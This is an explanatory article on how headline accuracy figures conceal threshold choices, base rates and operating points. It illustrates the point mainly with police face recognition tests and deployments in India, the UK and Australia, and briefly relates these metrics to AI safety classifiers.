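# How headline accuracy figures hide threshold choices, and what AI safety metrics can learn from biometric testing

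## What does it mean to call a system "99% accurate"?

Accuracy is the share of cases that a system gets right. Companies and police forces quote it for face recognition software, doctors quote it for diagnostic tests, and AI developers quote similar figures for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes and can be used to detect dangerous requests to a chatbot or misbehaviour by an AI agent. Most of these systems first produce a numerical score, then answer yes or no by comparing it with a threshold that somebody has chosen. The accuracy figure depends on that threshold, and on which cases the testers used and in what mix. Engineers in biometrics, the recognition of people from their faces, fingerprints, irises or voices, have measured systems of this kind for decades, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI safety.

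A case from India shows how easily people confuse a similarity threshold with accuracy. In July 2022 the Delhi Police answered a records request from the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, about the face recognition software they used in criminal investigations. *Explained*, by Tripathi and Jain of the foundation, reports that the police said they treat matches above 80% similarity as positive. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, then reported that the system was at most 80% accurate. Biometric Update, a trade publication, pointed out the mistake in *Indian police using 80 percent facial recognition confidence threshold* (2022), but had to correct its own article for the same mix-up. Wired's *The Low Threshold for Face Recognition in New Delhi* (2022) also says the police accept "80 percent accuracy and above". National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition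 to catch accused* first calls 80% the accuracy rate, then explains that it measures similarity, and then quotes someone who wrongly concludes that it leaves a 20% margin of error.

The 80% is the minimum similarity score the police require from the software before they call two faces a match. It doesn't measure how often those matches are right, so raising it to 90% would not make the system 90% accurate. Tripathi and Jain also note that the police gave no reason for choosing 80%.

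### From a score to a decision

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. A high score suggests that both photographs show the same person. The US National Academies report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns against reading the score as a probability or a "percentage match", because every developer uses its own scale. Some scales run from 0 to 100, others from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3, and no standard governs what the values mean. A score of 80 may therefore be strong evidence in one product and almost none in another. Specialists also misread these scores. *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a strict threshold as one at which the algorithm is "99% certain".

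Suppose that testers collect 1,000 pairs of photographs. In 100 pairs both pictures show the same person, and in 900 they show two different people. The software scores every pair from 0 to 100. (All these counts are invented.) Same-person scores bunch towards the top of the scale and different-person scores towards the bottom. If the two bunches never touched, a threshold in the gap between them would produce no errors. In practice they overlap. A blurred or badly lit photograph pulls a same-person score down, and a family resemblance pushes a different-person score up. Wherever the threshold goes, some pairs end up on the wrong side of it. With the threshold at 80, the result might look like this:

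| | Match (score of 80 or more) | No match (score below 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person (100 pairs) | 58 true positives | 42 false negatives, or misses |
| Different people (900 pairs) | 9 false positives | 891 true negatives |

The true positive rate, which many AI papers call recall, is the share of real positives that the system flags, here 58 out of 100, or 58%. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 58 out of 67, or 87%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real positives, here 10%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. It flagged 58 positives and left 891 negatives unflagged, so its accuracy is 949 out of 1,000, or 94.9%. The threshold of 80 does not correspond to any of these rates.

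The Delhi Police also used one of these terms in their own way, classing matches below 80% as "false positives" that need corroborating evidence. In ordinary usage, a result below the threshold is a negative. Whether it is a true or a false negative depends on who is actually in the photographs, which can't be determined from the score. Tripathi and Jain worry that the police may keep investigating people whom their own threshold has ruled out, in which case the 80% threshold would only separate two levels of suspicion.

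More recent figures from Delhi show how little can be learned from a count of flags without the rest of the table. In August 2026 the police told India's Supreme Court that their system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at a protest over seven days in July, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports that at least 25 of them were in jail at the time. Subtracting those 25 leaves 99% of the matches, which is an upper limit on precision rather than the system's accuracy, since jail records expose a false match only when the wrongly named person is in jail. If false matches fall evenly across the database, and if one in ten people in it were in jail that week (an invented share), then 25 known errors would imply about 250 in all, and precision would drop to 91%. Neither percentage gives the false positive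 rate, which also depends on how many people without records walked past the cameras.

### Sliding the threshold

Lowering the threshold in the invented test catches more of the same-person pairs and lets in more of the others:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 58% | 1% | 87% | 94.9% |
| 60 | 85% | 4% | 70% | 94.9% |
| 40 | 95% | 10% | 51% | 90.5% |

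Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 removes 27 misses and adds 27 false positives. Accuracy stays the same because it weighs both kinds of error equally, but a police force looking for a missing child and a bank guarding an account would want very different rows of this table. According to the National Academies, the right threshold depends on the relative costs of the two errors and on the statistics of the images. The system's owner sets the threshold, often on the vendor's recommendation.

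Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates the system has at one threshold. Plotting the operating points for all possible thresholds gives a curve. The older way to draw it is the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. When the threshold is above every score, the system flags nothing, so the curve starts at 0% on both axes. As the threshold falls, the curve passes through 1% and 58%, then 4% and 85%, then 10% and 95%, and it ends at 100% on both, where the system flags everything. A better system's curve climbs more steeply at the left edge.

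*The DET curve in assessment of detection task performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) introduced the detection error trade-off (DET) curve with examples from speaker and language recognition. It plots misses where the ROC curve plots hits, so both axes show errors and lower is better on each. The same three points become 1% and 42%, 4% and 15%, and 10% and 5%. The axes are also stretched to give small error rates more room, so two good systems that would be squashed together in the corner of an ROC plot are easy to tell apart. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the DET curve is a straight line.

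People often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the software in the invented test reported only which of the four score bands a pair fell into, with the table's thresholds as the boundaries, its AUROC would be about 0.96, counting ties as half. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing two systems before anyone has decided how to use them, but it doesn't show how many misses or false alarms a user should expect.

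### What goes into the accuracy figure

Accuracy can be rebuilt from three ingredients. Write b for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. A share b of the cases are positives, and the system gets a fraction TPR of those right. The remaining 1 − b are negatives, and it gets 1 − FPR of those right. Hence:

accuracy = b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR)

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the same identity in medical terms, with sensitivity for TPR, specificity for 1 − FPR and prevalence for b. Accuracy is the simple average of sensitivity and specificity when half the cases are positive, but it is close to specificity alone when positives are rare.

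With its threshold left at 80, the invented system is 78.5% accurate on a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, 94.9% accurate on the original test, with one positive in ten, and 99.0% accurate on a test with one positive in a thousand. The software, the threshold and both error rates are the same in all three tests, and the system always misses 42% of the people it is supposed to find. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate on the last test, at 99.9%.

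The same problem occurs in medical testing with ordinary sample sizes. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* describes a hypothetical test that finds 9 infected patients, misses 20 and correctly clears 300. The test is 94% accurate even though it misses more than two thirds of the infections.

Suppose a system is "99% accurate" and one case in a hundred is a real positive. The system gets 1% of all cases wrong, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which ones. The errors could all be misses, in which case the system catches no real positives and raises no false alarms. They could also all be false positives, so that it catches every real positive and wrongly flags about 1% of the other cases. A reader needs the operating point to tell these possibilities apart, and needs the base rate as well to apply the figure to another setting.

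Even those are not enough, because TPR and FPR are measured on a particular test population of people and images (or prompts, or tasks). The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 return the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of mugshots of 12 million people. The photographs in that test were mostly taken under controlled conditions with a cooperative subject. The committee writes that accuracy "falls off sharply" without those conditions, and it wants every accuracy figure to come with a description of how the photographs were acquired.

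### One face against one, and one face against many

Face recognition software does two jobs. In verification, or one-to-one recognition, it compares a face with the single stored photograph of the person someone claims to be, as when a phone unlocks. In identification, or one-to-many recognition, it compares a face with everyone in a reference database. Police forces generally want identification. The Economic Times also gave 99.97% as the best accuracy the Delhi software could reach, but that figure appears to come from verification, because CSIS cites exactly 99.97% as a top score for verification against clear reference photographs.

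One-to-many testing has its own error rates, which separate mated searches, where the person is in the database, from non-mated searches, where the person is not. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-1 formally defines biometric errors and sets requirements for testing.

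The 99.9% for the mugshot database covers only mated searches. How the same software treats a stranger depends on how its owner configures it. The National Academies explain that criminal investigators usually run searches with no threshold and get back a fixed number of the most similar faces for a human to review. The software then returns candidates whether or not the person is in the database, so its FPIR is 100%. That can be a sensible way to generate leads, but it leaves a reviewer who may be untrained or in a hurry to reject every wrong candidate. A casino checking its customers against a list of known cheats, by contrast, needs a high threshold because nearly all of its searches are non-mated. Biometric Update reports a result in a more useful form, which gives both rates. In a US government test of an airport scenario, software by the company Idemia had a true identification rate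 of 99.7% when tuned to a false identification rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Repeated chances

A search of a large database gives the software many opportunities to make a false match. If an event has probability p on each occasion, the chance that it does not happen on one occasion is 1 − p. The chance that it never happens in n independent occasions is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

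1 − (1 − p)^n

A 5% chance, taken ten times, comes to about 40%.

John Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, compares the chance of a false accept in a single comparison with the chance in a search of a whole database. Reported sizes for the Delhi Police database range from over 20,000 records to about 350,000, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. If the software made one false match per million comparisons, an invented rate, a search for someone not in the database would return a false match about 2% of the time with the smaller database and about 30% of the time with the larger. "One in a million" and "three in ten" could therefore both be correct error rates for the same system at the same threshold, the first counted per comparison and the second per search. A system that searches a database therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that checks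 a single claimed identity, a point that *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* makes for biometrics in general.

The number of false matches grows faster still when everyone in a database is compared with everyone else. *Searching for doppelgängers* describes a "biometric birthday problem", the chance that at least two people in a database match each other. A database of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so with a false match rate of one in a thousand, at least one false match is more likely than not once the database holds 38 people.

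The formula assumes that the events are independent, which is often untrue. Someone who submits the same photograph ten times gets the same score each time, so a 5% risk stays at 5%. If no two of the ten events can happen together, the risk is their sum, 50%. Without knowing how the events are related, we can say only that the risk is between 5% and 50%. Face databases violate the assumption because they contain relatives. The National Academies point out that identical twins almost always produce high-scoring false matches, so a stricter threshold that works well against strangers does very little against a twin.

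## How much do the results change when only the threshold moves?

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group, tested Rekognition, face recognition software that Amazon was selling to police forces. The ACLU searched for all 535 members of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs, using Amazon's default threshold of 80%. The software matched 28 members, about 5%, to arrest photographs of other people. Amazon replied that 80% was suitable for pictures of chairs or hot dogs, but that police should use 99%. It then ran its own test on members of Congress at 99% and reported no false matches.

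Amazon's result doesn't show how much the threshold mattered, because the company also changed the data. It replaced the arrest photographs with an academic collection of more than 850,000 faces. A bigger database gives the software more chances to make a false match, which makes zero false matches more impressive. But the academic pictures may have been clearer or included fewer people who look like members of Congress. Running the ACLU's photographs again at 99% would have separated the two effects. A count of false matches also leaves out the true matches missed at a stricter threshold.

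The advice to police was somewhat unsettled. Amazon's first statement to the press had recommended a 95% threshold. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it used no threshold.

### One set of searches, five thresholds

A cleaner experiment changes only the threshold and keeps the software, photographs and database fixed. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes one. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested Cognitec software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. British police use this software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, for those most similar to a face from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports around 25,000 searches a month.

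The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets. The photographs were custody-style portraits, smartphone shots like those officers take on patrol, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The reference database held about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men, plus a custody-style portrait of each volunteer. The laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches, with the volunteer's portrait in the database, and 3,914 non-mated searches, with that portrait left out.

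With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, or 99.91%. It ranked the right person second in two of the other three and could not process the photograph in the third.

This figure doesn't measure the risk to innocent people, because it covers only mated searches, where the right photograph just has to score higher than the others, however low that score is. A police force could search for a thousand people who have never been in custody, receive a thousand lists of uninvolved people, and still quote 99.91%.

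Setting a threshold gives the software a way to return nobody. The laboratory published the TPIR and FPIR at five thresholds. The other columns here follow from those rates and the number of searches:

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | Mated searches missed | Non-mated searches with a false match | Accuracy over all searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | about 285 | 0 | 96.2% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | about 91 | about 8 | 98.7% |
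| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | about 35 | about 106 | 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | about 18 | about 513 | 92.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | about 7 | about 1,276 | 82.7% |
| None | 99.91% | nearly 100% | 3 | nearly all 3,914 | 47.3% |

The setting with the best TPIR has by far the worst accuracy. The TPIR barely changes between a threshold of 0.80 and no threshold, so someone who knew only the TPIR would miss that the FPIR rises from under 3% to nearly 100%.

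The number of false matches added for each extra correct match also rises as the threshold falls. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 recovers about 250 missed people and adds about 106 false matches, which many investigators would consider a good trade. Lowering it again to 0.70 recovers only about 28 more people and adds about 1,170 false matches, or around 40 for each person found. A murder squad with time to check every candidate might still accept that. These ratios come from a test in which nearly half the searches were for people in the database, and they get worse when that share is smaller.

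The rates wouldn't carry over unchanged to police work either, because the real database is about a hundred times larger. If every photograph brought an independent chance of a false match, the FPIR of 0.2% at 0.85 would grow to about 19%. The real increase is probably smaller, because some people's photographs produce many more false matches than others, but adding photographs to a database never removes a false match. At 0.90 there were no false matches in 3,914 searches, but even if those searches had been independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.08%. It could be higher still, because the searches were not independent, with each volunteer accounting for about ten of them.

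The test photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but police often have much worse images. The National Physical Laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores of both true and false matches, so users may need a different threshold. When it calculated the FPIR, the laboratory also excluded comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins.

### The same threshold for everyone

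A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. This table gives the laboratory's FPIR by the sex and ethnicity of the person in the search photograph, with the TPIR at 0.90 in the last column:

| | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.90 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
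| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a false match in 9.9% of non-mated searches for Black women, 0.4% of those for Black men and 0.1% of those for White women. Similarity scores between different people reach higher values in some groups than in others, so the same threshold produces more false matches in those groups. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) also varied by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those aged 42 and over. The differences by ethnicity and age, and between Black women and Black men, were statistically significant, but the difference between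 Asian women and Asian men could be due to chance.

The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the software produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women "at certain settings". The gap is real, but the ratio is imprecise because only about 800 of the non-mated searches were for White women. Their false positive rate of 0.1% comes to about one false match, and a second would have halved the ratio. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. It falls to about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70, even though the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. Someone who wanted the bias to look small could quote the ratio at 0.70, where the bias does the most harm.

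Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the inequality in false matches, because no group has any, but exposes another in how often the software misses people. It found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the White volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers, and these differences are also significant. The two kinds of error affect different people. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect. A miss deprives the police of a lead, and may leave a victim's case without a suspect or a family without news of a missing relative.

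At 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in FPIR. It therefore looked for bias in false matches at 0.80 and for bias in misses at 0.90, where there was enough variation to measure. The choice was sensible and the laboratory explained it, but another tester could have looked at false matches only at 0.85 and truthfully reported no significant bias in the same software. The number of volunteers also affects the result. Under one of the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so with fewer volunteers a larger variation would have passed. The laboratory says this is partly why it needed 401 people.

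### Who the police search for

The table sorts false matches by the person in the search photograph, but the people at risk of harm are those in the database who look like that person, most of whom belong to the same group. To see who they were, the laboratory counted the top-ranked candidates in the non-mated searches.

If the police searched equally often for each of the six groups, Black women would make up 37% of these false candidates and White men 4% at a threshold of 0.70. With no threshold, the shares would be 20% and 13%. A stricter threshold makes false candidates rarer in every group, but the remaining ones are spread less evenly across the groups.

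The laboratory then reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, the share of Black women fell from 37% to 9% and the share of White men rose from 4% to 29%. The chance that a non-mated search returned anyone fell from 34% to 13%, with no change to the software or the threshold. Applying the same weights to the group rates at 0.80 gives an FPIR of about 0.6%, compared with 2.7% for the test as a whole. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does.

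That holds for the shares in these examples, but it does not show that the software is unbiased. In the arrest figures that the laboratory used, Black women account for 1% of arrests and White men for 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of the false candidates is about nine times their share of arrests, while White men's is less than half of theirs. Part of this excess comes from the test database, where Black women supplied a sixth of the photographs, probably far more than in real custody records. The rest is consistent with the group rates in the table. Reweighting also does not correct for any bias in the arrest figures. If the police search for some groups more than their offending warrants, those groups will supply more of the false candidates even when the software has the same error rates for everyone.

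### The police raise the threshold, then lower it

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The documents record that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex, but also contain complaints that a "once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit".

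So 42 of every 100 searches returned someone under the old threshold but no one under the new one. The figures do not show how many of those 42 had found the right person, and the case for the reversal depends on that number.

We can make a rough guess from the laboratory's rates if we assume that the new threshold was 0.90 (the council has not disclosed it) and that the software performed as well on police images as on the volunteers' photographs. There would be almost no false matches at 0.90, so all 14 remaining searches would have found the right person. Since the software finds about 92% of the people who are in the database, about 15 of the 100 searches must have been for people in it. The higher threshold would then have made the police miss about one correct match and spared them 41 lists that contained only the wrong people.

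But police images are often poor, and a blurred face lowers the score of a true match. Many of the 42 could have been correct matches that scored just below the new threshold, in which case the forces had good reason to complain. The police could find out by sampling the lost searches and checking how many had led to a suspect whom other evidence confirmed. Without that check, a drop in leads could mean fewer criminals caught or fewer innocent people investigated.

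The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, but the *Summary* says that at the police's operational setting the software succeeds in "over 99%" of searches where the person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the TPIR is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reaches 99% only at about 0.80. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, the police use a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the FPIR in the test ranged from about 3% to nearly 100%. The Home Office gave the public only the TPIR, which stays almost the same across those thresholds. It described the bias in words, saying that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

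### Can human review make up for a low threshold?

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never makes the decision. A trained operator looks at every candidate, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and the police treat the result as intelligence that needs corroboration. On this view, false candidates take up some staff time but rarely hurt anyone, while a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. The council's documents record no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

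Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that false matches waste police resources too. In a statement by their association, the APCC (2025), four of the officials who oversee police forces accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but put this down to "luck" rather than "design". They objected that the communities affected had not been told. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, found out more than a year later. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office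 and the police.

The absence of reported wrongful arrests is fairly weak evidence. Police forces can only report the errors they notice, and nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look into it.

The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that the results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted on potential matches without enough corroboration, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. The safety of a low threshold depends on the human review that follows it. These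 findings undermine the assurance that this review happens every time, though they don't show that it usually fails.

The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. That is well above the 56% recorded before the threshold rise in 2024. The kinds of images may have changed and the count may include other police databases, so the increase does not prove that the police have since lowered the threshold further. Like the earlier percentages, the 74% does not show how many matches were correct.

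The inspectors called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. A week before their report, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

The Home Office has also bought a replacement for Cognitec's software, an Idemia algorithm that will run in a new national face-matching service. In December 2025, it planned to run operational tests in early 2026 and expected to start using the new software that year. The inspectors still described an algorithm that wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, so the old software was probably still running during at least part of their inspection.

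According to the *Summary*, the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm also showed no significant demographic variation in false matches at thresholds of 0.85 and above. The police had already tried a threshold that greatly reduced the bias, but they dropped it within weeks because it returned too little. Whether the new algorithm is an improvement therefore depends on how many true matches it finds at the settings with no significant demographic variation, and on whether the police keep using those settings.

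## Why can most alarms be wrong when the error rate is tiny?

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition. Cameras scanned the faces of people walking past, and software compared each face with a watchlist of people the police wanted to find. If a similarity score exceeded the threshold, nearby officers received an alert. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six trials, which the two University of Essex researchers observed from start to finish. The software produced 46 alerts, of which 42 were suitable for analysis. Officers looked at the pictures and dismissed 16 of the 42. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd, and checked the identity of 22. The software had matched 14 of those 22 incorrectly and eight correctly.

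News outlets reported that four in five of the people flagged by police facial recognition cameras were innocent, while the police cited an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. The statistician Lumley, in *Facial recognition*, points out that both figures describe the same events. Critics divided the errors by the number of alerts. Only eight of 42 alerts were confirmed as correct, and the other 34 make up 81% of the total. The police instead divided the errors by the tens of thousands of faces scanned. If the cameras scanned 34,000 faces (an invented number of about the right size), 34 errors would give a rate of 0.1%.

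"Four in five wrong" also slightly overstates the evidence. Officers proved only 14 of the 42 alerts wrong, and nobody checked the identity of the 16 people they dismissed or the four they lost. Most of the 16 were probably false matches, but Fussey and Murray warn against assuming that the officers judged the pictures well, since 14 of the 22 people they checked were not the person the software had matched them to. An earlier evaluation in South Wales counted an alert as false only if an operator rejected it. By that definition, 38% of the London alerts would count as false.

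### Per face or per alert

The police figure is an FPIR in which every passer-by who isn't on the watchlist counts as a non-mated search. Essex Police (2026) divide the number of these people who trigger an alert by everyone who passes the camera. Strictly, the denominator should exclude people on the watchlist, but there are too few of them to matter. The result is the chance that the camera will flag a passer-by who isn't on the list. It doesn't depend on how many wanted people are in the crowd, so it is a fairer way to compare software used in different places than the share of alerts that are false. On a street with no wanted people, every alert would be false, even from an excellent system.

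The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) calculates the error rate per alert, and objects that the police figure doesn't reflect how many people the system correctly finds. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one true one. The error rate was 0.081% per face and 87.5% per alert. If a deployment scanned 100,000 people, produced 17 false alerts and found nobody, its per-face error rate would still be only 0.017%. The per-alert figure measures how likely the system is to have the wrong person once it has flagged someone. An officer about to stop that person needs to know this, and so does anyone deciding whether the operation is worth running.

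The share of alerts that are false, the measure critics prefer, can also mislead when it pools results from older and newer algorithms. By May 2023, Big Brother Watch had counted 150 false alerts among 175 from the Metropolitan Police's deployments since 2016, or 86%. But 95 of the 150 came from one event, the Notting Hill Carnival of 2017, where the police used an older algorithm. In the group's list of deployments from January 2022 onwards, 3 of 19 alerts were false, or 16%, so the share had fallen a great deal by the time the group published the total.

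Lumley objects to the police figure because not using the software at all would give an even lower error rate. This holds even if missed people count as errors. Switching the cameras off during the six London trials would have lost eight confirmed identifications and avoided at least 14 false alerts, and probably about 30. He argues for weighing the harm done by false matches against the benefit of true ones. Doctors use screening tests with worse error rates, but patients consent to the test and to any follow-up.

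### From the base rate to precision

Precision follows from the two error rates and the base rate b, here the share of searches that are mated. Correct flags make up b × TPR of all searches, and false flags make up (1 − b) × FPR. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The chance that a search is mated is b before the system responds and equals the precision after a flag.

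At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software tested for the Home Office had a TPR of 99.0% and an FPR of 2.7%. With those rates, 10,000 searches would produce:

| Share of searches that are mated | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 243 | 80% |
| 1% | 99 | 267 | 27% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 270 | 3.5% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because almost all the searches in every row are non-mated. But the number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate.

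The same rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of a mated search by TPR / FPR, about 37 here. If one search in ten is mated, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to about 4 to 1. If one in a hundred is mated, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 1 to 2.7. Most flags are therefore wrong whenever fewer than about one search in 38 is mated, even though the software flags only 2.7% of strangers.

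The calculation assumes that a search returns either the right person or a false match. In practice a mated search can return the right person along with several lookalikes, or miss the right person and return someone else. If each wrong candidate counted as a separate false flag, precision would be lower than in the table.

### A change of base rate can change the winner

The base rate also affects which threshold looks more accurate. At 0.90 the Cognitec software had a TPR of 91.9% and produced no false matches in the test. Putting these rates into the formula for accuracy gives:

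| Share of searches that are mated | Accuracy at 0.80 | Accuracy at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

The lower threshold, 0.80, finds 7.1 more people in every hundred mated searches and wrongly flags 2.7 more in every hundred non-mated ones. These differences cancel out when about 28% of searches are mated. A test set with a larger share of mated searches will therefore make 0.80 look like the more accurate setting, while a smaller share will favor the higher threshold, even with the same software and photographs.

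Precision doesn't reverse in this way, because the threshold with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR has the higher precision at any base rate. But precision doesn't measure misses. A system whose only alarm was correct would have a precision of 100%, even if it missed a thousand other wanted people.

### Recent results from Essex and Western Australia

Newer deployments have produced far fewer false alerts than the London trials, by either measure. Police in Essex, east of London, use Corsight software. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* covers 38 deployments up to February 2025, and Superintendent Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026) gives later totals for 76 deployments. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final totals for a five-month trial that ended on 31 October 2026.

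| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, to February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.00026% | 1.6% |
| Essex, later total | 2,586,230 | about 350 | 4 | 0.00015% | 1.1% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The headline accuracy of 99.9997% came from the first row. A system that never raised an alert would have been 99.98% accurate if the only wanted people in those crowds were the 60 whom the software found. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is more careful, stating that accuracy "cannot be explained by a single figure".

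Western Australia's police published the 0.00065% error rate as evidence of "a high level of system accuracy". Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how they calculated it, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The figure is correct as a rate per face scanned. The rate per alert is 3.1%, which is nearly 5,000 times higher but still low. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest, but that all of them led to an interaction with the person concerned. Officers were supposed to check the pictures first, but that check evidently stopped none of the nine.

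These results are good because the false positive rate is extremely low, even though wanted people are rare. Correct alerts came about once in 7,400 faces in Essex and once in 4,900 in Western Australia. National police guidance in England and Wales, cited in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people in most situations. Suppose one passer-by in 5,000 is on the watchlist and the software finds 89% of them. Among a million passers-by, it would find 178 wanted people and, at the guidance limit, produce about 1,000 false alerts. A force could therefore follow the guidance while about 85% of its alerts were wrong.

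The police can also raise precision without changing the software, through their choice of watchlist and location. Tony Porter, Corsight's privacy chief, told Biometric Update that a watchlist of suspects from the area had helped the results in Essex. Local suspects are more likely to walk past a local camera, which raises the base rate. Location had a visible effect in Western Australia, where three deployments at the Perth Royal Show scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts. That alert rate per face was less than a third of the rate elsewhere in the trial. If false alerts came at the trial's average rate per face, one or two of those 15 were false, or about 10%, compared with 3% of alerts across the whole trial.

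Police sometimes release only the count that looks best. The Metropolitan Police announced "just one false alert" from almost half a million faces in a pilot in Croydon, south London. The force had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* appeared. Readers can't calculate the precision without the total number of alerts.

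### The people who walk past

In live use, officers discover false alerts when they stop the person and check who it is. When the software misses a wanted person, that person walks on and nobody knows. The system in Western Australia didn't save images of people who triggered no alert, so nobody can check for misses later.

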